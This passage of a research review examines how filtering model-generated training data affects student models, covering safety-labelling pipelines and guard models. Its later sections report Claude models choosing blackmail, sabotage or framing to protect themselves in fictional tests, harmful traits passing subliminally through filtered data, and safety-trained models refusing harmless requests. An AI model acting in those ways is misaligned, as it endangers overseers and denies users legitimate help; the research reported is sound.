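The strict filter's nine-point gain is far larger than chance would produce with 1,000 inputs. The milder filter's 1.4-point lead over human-written data could easily be due to chance. The strict filter removed 1.9 million statements that the milder one kept. About 85% of those were good, but the student still improved by 4.6 points, probably because the data had millions of statements on similar themes that could replace the good ones lost.

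This study also had no random-deletion control, but deleting 60% of the data at random seems unlikely to raise acceptance by nine points. More seriously, the critic was trained on crowd workers' verdicts, and crowd workers then judged the student models, so the filter selected for the same quality that the test measured. In the stress study, the filter was trained on experts' views of the reasoning, while the test counted correct labels, so one would expect a smaller gain.

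A filter can separate good data from bad very well and still have a small effect on the student model. In *Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to check their answers about an image by marking the relevant region and looking again. Their training data came from simulated dialogues in which a teacher corrects a student. The filter kept a dialogue only if the teacher's score rose at every turn and reached the maximum, the final answer matched the known answer, and the marks on the image fitted the text. People and GPT-4o-mini rated samples on a five-point scale without knowing which had been kept. The kept dialogues averaged 4.7 and the discarded ones 1.8.

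The student model trained on about 35,000 unfiltered dialogues scored 55.87 on MM-Vet, a test of 218 questions about images. The student trained on only the 24,000 that passed the filter scored 58.81. The same model scored 56.60 before any training on the dialogues, so the unfiltered data may have made it slightly worse. But the gap between the two students is equivalent to only about six questions, the runs weren't repeated, and no student was trained on dialogues left after random deletion for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also report 55.87 for a different training mixture, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

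Reducing some of the failed dialogues to a plain question and answer, instead of discarding them, had a larger effect. When these made up a quarter of the training data, the score rose to 66.70. At 40%, it was only 60.32, so scores on this test seem to move a lot with small changes in the data. Even so, the result supports keeping a sound answer when its reasoning fails the filter.

Only one of these studies compares a filter with random selection of the same size. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to summarise news articles, had it write summaries for a much larger set, and trained new students on 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the results. They chose the summaries in four ways:

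- by word overlap with the summaries that professionals had written;
- by how probable a fine-tuned Llama-3 found each summary;
- by how probable Llama-2 itself found each summary;
- at random.

The first method did best, though it selected data using the same measure as the test. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, yet its selections did about as well as random ones. Without the students trained on random selections, the team could have credited Llama-3 with improvements that came from having more data.

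Llama-2's selections did better than random ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 tended to select articles that were easy to learn from, so the student models improved because the mix of articles changed. A filter for stress rationales could also remove hard posts unnoticed, which might raise accuracy on typical ones.

### Students that learn from flawed data

Some student models improve considerably when trained on data that contains many errors. In *Learn Beyond The Answer*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo add a reflection to about 15,000 mathematics solutions. Each reflection solved the problem another way and then worked through a related problem. The team read 50 reflections and found that almost all of those for grade-school problems were correct. For the harder problems in the MATH dataset, 24% of the alternative solutions and 28% of the follow-up problems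 contained errors.

Training on all the reflections, including those with errors, raised Mistral-7B's average over seven mathematics tests from 40.2% to 47.0% and Gemma-7B's from 44.7% to 52.3%. Both models also improved on MATH. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4-turbo write new solutions to the problems. If all five attempts at a problem were wrong, they kept the last one, and the student models again improved.

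They give two reasons for not filtering. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first error, so deleting it loses useful material. They also cite three earlier papers as showing that verification often adds little. Their study shows that flawed data can help, but it has no filtered version for comparison, so a filtered set might have helped more. Their error rates for MATH are based on 25 reflections, so the true rates could be under 10% or over 40%.

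The student stopped writing before it reached the reflection, which came after the answer, but this can't be the main reason the errors were harmless. When the team moved the reflection in front of the answer, the average on the seven tests fell only from 56.8% to 55.3%.

The kind of error probably matters more. A slip in one algebra problem has little in common with a slip in the next, so the student has no consistent mistake to learn. The answer-conditioned mathematics solutions, however, tended to state the answer early, and the student's accuracy suffered even though every final answer was right. Filtering may therefore help much more when it removes a shared fault than when it removes unrelated slips.

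The starting quality of the data matters too. If 96% of the items are already sound, as with the reflections on grade-school problems, even a perfect filter would remove only 4%.

### When an imperfect selector helps

Feng and colleagues also worked out how good a selector has to be in a simplified case with two labels. Let *p* be the share of wrong labels in the generated data, *φ* the chance that the selector keeps a right label and *ψ* the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Among the kept items, right labels outnumber wrong ones if

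$$(1-p)\,\varphi > p\,\psi, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}.$$

The value on the right is the *breakdown point*. With unlimited data, a simple student model reaches perfect accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below this point, and learns the labels reversed if the share is above it. The examples below are invented, though the second uses rates that would fit CogInstruct's filter.

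| Selector | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak | 95% | 43% | 69% |
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Worse than random | 40% | 60% | 40% |

A selector can therefore make many mistakes and still help, as long as it keeps right labels more often than wrong ones. The formula also shows why filtering sometimes adds nothing. If 27% of the labels are wrong, the error rate is already well below the 50% limit for training a student without a selector. Any benefit from filtering must then arise because the data is limited or the errors are not random. Most of the 27% that experts rejected in CogInstruct were not wrong labels, so the formula applies there only by analogy.

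Real student models move more gradually between success and failure. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, then trained students on its answers. The first model was wrong about 80% of the time, and a student trained on ten million of its unchecked answers did even worse. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. Students began to beat the original model when wrong answers passed the filter about half as often as right ones. The formula would have required them to pass only a quarter as often.

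The same experiment shows why the selector should use information from outside the model. When the model generated 50 answers per matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but its top-ranked answer was right only 19% of the time, so its own ranking often failed to pick out a right answer it had generated.

The formula treats each error as an independent coin toss. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that a model's errors depend on what it has learned, and that the selector has beliefs of its own, which may be wrong. In their analysis, a model repeatedly generates data, a selector removes whatever conflicts with its beliefs, and the model trains on the rest. The expected error of the result has two parts:

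$$\text{error} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

Filtering lowers variance, the scatter that comes from training on random samples. It can also add bias by pulling the model towards the selector's beliefs.

Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. It starts at 13, and the selector rejects estimates far from 11. The first rounds of filtering and training bring the model closer to 10, but after many rounds it settles at 11. If it had started at 10.2, the same selector would have made it less accurate. A stricter selector changes how fast the model reaches 11, but the model still settles there.

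The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits it generated became much clearer with a filter on that output and degenerated without one.

CogInstruct trained its student once, so the student would get only the first part of this effect. The danger grows if the student annotates the next dataset and the same classifier filters it. If that classifier rejects "non-stressed" rationales with alarming words, fewer of them would remain after each round, and later models would drift towards treating every mention of panic as current stress.

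### Faults that no single item shows

A filter judges annotations one at a time, so it can miss errors that form a pattern across the dataset. Suppose a researcher uses a stress detector to compare 1,000 posts about money with 1,000 posts about relationships, and that half the writers in each group are stressed. The detector is right 90% of the time in both groups, but its errors go in opposite directions:

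| Topic | Truly stressed | Calm posts labelled stressed | Stressed posts labelled calm | Labelled stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 500 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| Relationships | 500 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The overall share of stressed writers is exactly right, but the researcher would report that people are much more stressed about money. Collecting more posts would only make the false result look more certain. Each wrong label could come with a fluent rationale, so a quality classifier might accept every one. If the annotator model has this bias, a student model trained on its labels will learn it too.

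The usual remedy is to have experts label a random sample within each topic, then adjust the model's rate by the average difference between their labels and the model's. In the money group, the experts would find that the model's rate of stressed labels is about 10 points too high, which lowers the estimate from 60% to about 50%. With 100 expert labels per topic, the margin of error is about six points, small enough to show that most of the 20-point gap comes from the model's labelling errors.

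Training data can also pass on traits unrelated to its visible content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even through solutions to school mathematics problems after the team had removed wrong answers and anything that looked harmful.

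The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it is unlikely to be a problem for CogInstruct, where GPT-4o wrote the data and a Llama model learned from it. It is more relevant to loops such as STaR, in which a model trains on its own rationales. Better filtering wouldn't solve the problem, since the numbers contained nothing suspicious. A team can use an annotator from another model family and test the student on questions unrelated to the task.

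### How to test a filter

The basic experiment needs three training sets. For CogInstruct, they would be all 5,295 annotations, the 4,282 that passed the filter, and 4,282 chosen at random. The random set should be redrawn each time the experiment is repeated. A fourth set, with the posts that passed the filter and their labels but no rationales, would show what the rationales contribute.

| Result | Likely explanation |
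|---|---|
| Filtered beats both of the others | The filter chose better training data |
| Filtered and random are equal, and both beat unfiltered | Less training helped, and the filter's choices added nothing |
| Filtered and random are equal, and both lose to unfiltered | The deleted data was useful, and the filter chose no better than chance |
| Filtered equals unfiltered, and both beat random | The filter made up for the lost data |

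Every student should train for the same number of steps, or the one trained on unfiltered data will get about 24% more training than the others. If the filter changes the balance of labels or pipeline stages, the team should add another random set with the same balance as the filtered set. Otherwise, a student could improve just because the filter removed most of the answer-conditioned rationales, and a simple rule could remove those without any experts.

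Each set needs several runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. If scores vary by about one point between seeds, five runs per set are enough to detect a difference of roughly 1.5 points. The three main sets would then need 15 runs, which is feasible for a model of this size. CogInstruct fine-tuned its student on consumer graphics cards.

Training with more seeds can't make up for a small test set. If two student models disagree on 10% of posts, distinguishing a 1.6-point gain from chance takes about 1,500 test posts, more than twice as many as CogInstruct's two test sets contain together. The two sources contain 6,651 labelled posts, so cross-validation could provide enough test posts.

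Finally, experts should rate explanations from each student model without knowing which data it trained on. These explanations should include some for posts that contain alarming words but have a "non-stressed" gold label, because the filter may have removed many such posts from the training data.

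## Safety labels, where there is often no answer key

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant how to secretly read a teenager's messages. Whether the request counts as harmful depends on whether the developer's policy treats it as parental supervision or covert surveillance, and two experts reading the same policy may disagree. If the dataset contains replies instead of labels, many replies could be acceptable, so the label-match filter has nothing to match and the pipeline needs another way to choose which items to keep.

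### Critique and revision against written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles. They started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. A second prompt, based on a randomly drawn principle, asks the model to criticise its reply.
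3. The model rewrites the reply to remove the faults.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on the original prompts and all the revisions, but leaves out the critiques.

The team used 182,831 such prompts, which gives about 731,000 revisions. It also trained the model on ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful.

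In Constitutional AI, even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first replies. Compared with revising directly, writing a critique first raised small models' harmlessness scores, which came from a model trained on human judgements, but it made almost no difference for large models. The critique may therefore help more by reminding the model to be careful than by identifying what is wrong with the reply. Constitutional AI could tolerate poor critiques because it discarded them before training, but CogInstruct needs sound reasoning because its student model learns to write that reasoning itself.

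Each further revision raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score. The first revision usually removed most of the harm.

In a second stage, a model chose which of two replies better followed a principle. The team used its choices to train another scoring model, which then guided reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain of its choice, and the team got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A pipeline that filters by a judge's confidence could have the same problem.

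Crowd workers then compared the models. They judged the new model more harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels after the first stage alone, but less harmful after the second. The comparison was probably unfair to the model trained on human labels, because workers had made those labels under instructions that ended up rewarding evasive replies, while the instructions for the final test favoured replies that engage with the request and explain any objection. Too much training also made the new model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

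A short list of principles is much easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, though Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose theirs ad hoc. Anthropic's current equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is far longer, at more than 20,000 words according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe it as crucial to training.

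### A judge that can read the policy

Constitutional AI trains a model on replies shaped by the principles, but not on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) also teaches the model the policy text. A reasoning model receives a request and the safety policy for that category of request, then writes reasoning that cites the policy, followed by a reply. A judge model, which is also given the policy, scores the reasoning and reply, and OpenAI filters the examples by score. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules.

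The training is meant to teach the model to refer to a policy that it won't see once trained. This resembles label leakage, but the model can memorise the policy because it is the same for every item, whereas a gold label varies.

The judge's reading of the policy takes the place of the gold label. People write the policy, but they don't label the reasoning or the replies. The judge also provides a reward during later reinforcement learning, so if it misreads a rule, the mistake can affect training twice.

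OpenAI reports that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. However, o1 differed from those models in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method, or the filter within it, contributed.

The choice of annotator model also affects how many harmful replies the judge has to filter out. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies the method with several annotator models, and the larger ones gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts.

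### Checking old labels against new ones

When safety labels exist, they often come from datasets with different rules. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, collected 1,918,565 labelled prompts and replies to train a guard model. They had a language model, GLM-5.1, relabel everything under one set of categories. They then compared the results with the old labels.

| Result | What happens to the item |
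|---|---|
| The new label matches the old one | The team keeps it without an expert check |
| The labels differ, and three more runs agree on a new label | Experts confirm the new label, or the team removes the item |
| The labels differ, and the three runs disagree | The item gets the label "borderline" |

This left 1,121,574 items, or 58%. The team then balanced the safety labels and types of risk, which reduced the dataset to 811,897.

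The rules don't seem to explain the first reduction. As described, an item leaves the dataset only if experts reject its new label, so they would have had to reject almost 800,000 items. At 30 seconds each, that would take more than 6,600 hours, so another filter probably removed many of them. Liu and colleagues don't report how many items the experts judged or how often the experts agreed with one another.

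The "borderline" label is a sensible way to keep ambiguous cases, but a model can answer consistently even where people disagree. If GLM-5.1 always read the parent's question as a request for surveillance, its three runs would agree even if experts were evenly split. Runs can also agree by chance. A model that chooses "unsafe" 80% of the time and "safe" otherwise will give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases.

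The finished guard model has four billion parameters and an average F1 of 0.878, compared with 0.858 for Qwen3Guard-8B, which is twice its size. The team did not train a version on the unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much the relabelling helped. They also don't report how often the model flags harmless requests. The closest evidence is its F1 on prompts from XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The model scored 0.929 and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.908, but F1 also reflects missed harmful requests.

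### Selecting 1,000 examples from 41,000

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025; not the CogInstruct team) filtered much more strictly in *STAR-1*. They cut 529,816 harmful requests to 40,961 by removing duplicates, and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. DeepSeek-R1 was then given each request with the relevant policy and wrote reasoning and a reply.

GPT-4o scored every result from 1 to 10 for safety, use of the right policy rules and soundness of reasoning. The team kept only the 2,368 results, about 6%, that had perfect scores on all three. It then repeatedly removed examples from overrepresented sources and kinds of harm until 1,000 remained. GPT-4o's scores therefore serve as the gold label, and the team describes no human check in the selection.

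Training on these examples raised the average safety rate of five reasoning models by 40 percentage points. The smallest model's rate rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and the largest model's from 68.4% to 96.1%. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell by about one point on average.

The team also compared the selected examples with 1,000 lower-scoring ones. This comparison is useful evidence because both sets are the same size.

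| Student model | No safety training | 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 1,000 top-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 83.9% | 93.3% |

Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the students' replies, so the gains aren't just a result of GPT-4o grading its own selections. A random selection would still have been a better baseline, because deliberately choosing lower-scoring examples could exaggerate the filter's benefit.

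The drawback was that the models refused many harmless requests. Two of the trained models answered only 68.9% of XSTest's harmless questions. All 1,000 training requests were harmful, so the models had no examples of harmless requests that merely look dangerous, and better filtering could not have supplied them. The team had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the harmful requests and added up to 915 of them, which raised the figure to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

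STAR-1 also avoids expert disagreement by leaving out requests whose harmfulness people would dispute. The parent's question might never have entered the dataset, and the safety rates are weak evidence of how the students would handle it.

### Reasoning can increase false alarms

*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama Guard to write a short "self-reflection" before its verdict. The name is slightly misleading, because the model analyses the user's request and not an earlier answer of its own. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reflections for 1,000 training prompts and was shown the gold label for each, so they are answer-conditioned rationales. The paper reports no human check of these reflections.

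The team also trained one version on labels alone and another on reflections that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the label. The test set contained 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 44 | 0.770 |
| Labels only | 643 | 98 | 0.860 |
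| Labels and reflections written without the label | 622 | 112 | 0.836 |
| Labels and reflections written with the label | 651 | 142 | 0.842 |

(The paper's text gives 34 false alarms for the untrained model, but its accuracy figure also fits 44.)

Most of the improvement came from the labels. Compared with training on labels alone, the full method caught eight more harmful prompts and flagged 44 more harmless ones. Among disguised requests, such as those framed as fiction or role-play, it caught 92.1% of the harmful prompts, compared with 84.5% for labels alone. But it also learned to flag some harmless role-play, such as a prompt that asked an "editor" to review a controversial article. Each version was trained only once, so small differences may not mean much.

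Liu and colleagues also found that including more reasoning in the training data can hurt the performance of DT-Guard, which outputs only labels when in use. Training without any reasoning gave an average F1 of 0.856, while including reasoning in every example lowered it to 0.828. Including it in all borderline examples and half of the others gave 0.860. The STAR-1 experiments also suggest that training data should match whether a model reasons before answering. Removing the reasoning from the data lowered the safety rate of three reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points, but slightly raised it for three ordinary models.

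Training on reasoning doesn't always increase needless refusals. In *SaRO*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reasoning about safety policies for a mix of safety-related and ordinary requests. They compared a Llama 3 model trained on this reasoning with one trained mainly on the same requests and answers without it. With the reasoning, successful attacks on one difficult test fell from 39.8% to 23.4%, and needless refusals fell from 14.6% to 7.8%. Further training on examples in which the model reconsiders an unsafe line of thought reduced successful attacks to 13.8% and left needless refusals about the same. The ordinary requests in the data may partly explain the contrast with STAR-1.

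Reasoning also seems more valuable when the policy changes. Sreedhar and colleagues trained guard models with and without reasoning and tested them on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, such as a ban on financial advice.

| Training data | F1 on standard benchmarks | F1 on custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
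| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |

On familiar rules, one sentence of reasoning worked as well as the full reasoning, which averaged 15 sentences, but the longer reasoning was clearly better on custom policies. A team that expects its policy to change therefore has more reason to use long rationales.

### Training on reasons for unfamiliar situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether training on reasons changes how a model acts in unfamiliar situations. They studied a known failure in which Claude models, in fictional tests, sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to protect themselves or reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

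The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. It then used the same kind of dilemma but asked for replies that weigh the ethical issues, and left the instructions that produced these replies out of the training data. In both cases, a judge model removed examples in which the AI misbehaved.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
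|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show that training on good behaviour alone had only a weak effect. Results were similar when the datasets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

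The last row is more surprising, because in the advice data the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader automated test of alignment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the original test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can hide a problem without solving it.

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice data. It wrote requests based on sections of Claude's constitution, improved them and drafted replies. A fresh instance then received each conversation with the relevant section and rewrote the reply to follow that section more closely. Without this rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

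This result does not necessarily contradict the poor record of intrinsic self-correction, because the reviewing model was given a written standard and asked to improve an open-ended reply rather than decide whether a label was right. There was also no correct label that it could change to a wrong one.

One limit of the evidence is that the replies with ethical reasoning may also have differed from the others in tone or care. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, and the team doesn't know whether the method will work as well on more capable ones. The team doesn't mention any human review of the examples in its account of how it made the data. The same model also wrote the data and learned from it, which is when hidden traits pass on most easily.

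### When annotator and judge share an error

The main objection to all these pipelines is that their models may make the same mistakes. If the annotator, the reviewing model and the judge all misread a rule in the same way, the error will pass every stage and the final dataset will look clean.

Suppose that 10% of annotations are bad and that reviewers share some fraction *s* of the errors behind them. Each reviewer catches 80% of the remaining errors and never rejects a good annotation. If the reviewers miss unshared errors independently, the share of the original pool that is bad and still accepted after *n* reviews is

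$$0.10\,\big[s + (1-s)\,(0.2)^n\big].$$

| Share of errors in common | Items the first reviewer accepts | Bad items left after one review | Bad items left after three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 94% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 96% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The reviewer accepts more items when it shares more of the annotator's errors, so high agreement can be a bad sign. Extra reviews by similar models also do little to catch the errors they share.

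In the Reflect-Guard experiments, the untrained model, the one trained on labels and the one trained on reflections all missed the same 78 harmful prompts. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about five misses. Many of the 78 concerned privacy or social stereotypes, including a question about how to see who a partner texts. Some of the prompts may be hard or have doubtful gold labels. A vote among these three models would still have missed all 78.

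*Teaching Claude Why* offers a more direct example. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered their first dilemmas with the preference model used in Claude's training, they got worse results than with a separately prompted judge. They believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. They don't give a figure for the difference, and the explanation is untested.

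Models may also judge their own work too leniently. The earlier puzzle experiment suggested this, but its comparison was uneven and covered only logical errors. None of the safety pipelines above reports a test of whether its judge favours replies from its own model family, so the size of this bias in safety data is unclear.

Using different model families should reduce this kind of favouritism. STAR-1 had a DeepSeek model write the data, an OpenAI model score it and a Meta model judge the students. But models from different companies can still share errors, especially if they were trained on similar text. As in the code-review experiments, adding a reviewer from a second family may catch more errors without proving better than having the stronger model review twice.

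Expert checks can find shared errors if the sample includes items on which the models agree. DT-Guard's experts saw only cases where the new label differed from the old one, so they could not find errors common to both. The old labels may not be independent of language models, since Sreedhar and colleagues describe two popular safety datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, as partly annotated by models. In the table above, a random sample of 200 accepted items would contain about 4 bad ones if the models shared no errors and about 12 if they shared half. If the experts agreed on the policy, they could often tell these two cases apart in an afternoon or two.

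Clearer policy text helps both experts and models. For the parent's question, a policy could state the age below which secret monitoring is acceptable and what kind of risk justifies it. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage overreaction, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve. Two experts can test a new rule by applying it separately to the same 50 requests, and any disagreement shows where the text needs work. But a judge that checks replies against a policy will also approve replies that follow a bad rule, so someone still has to decide whether the policy is right.
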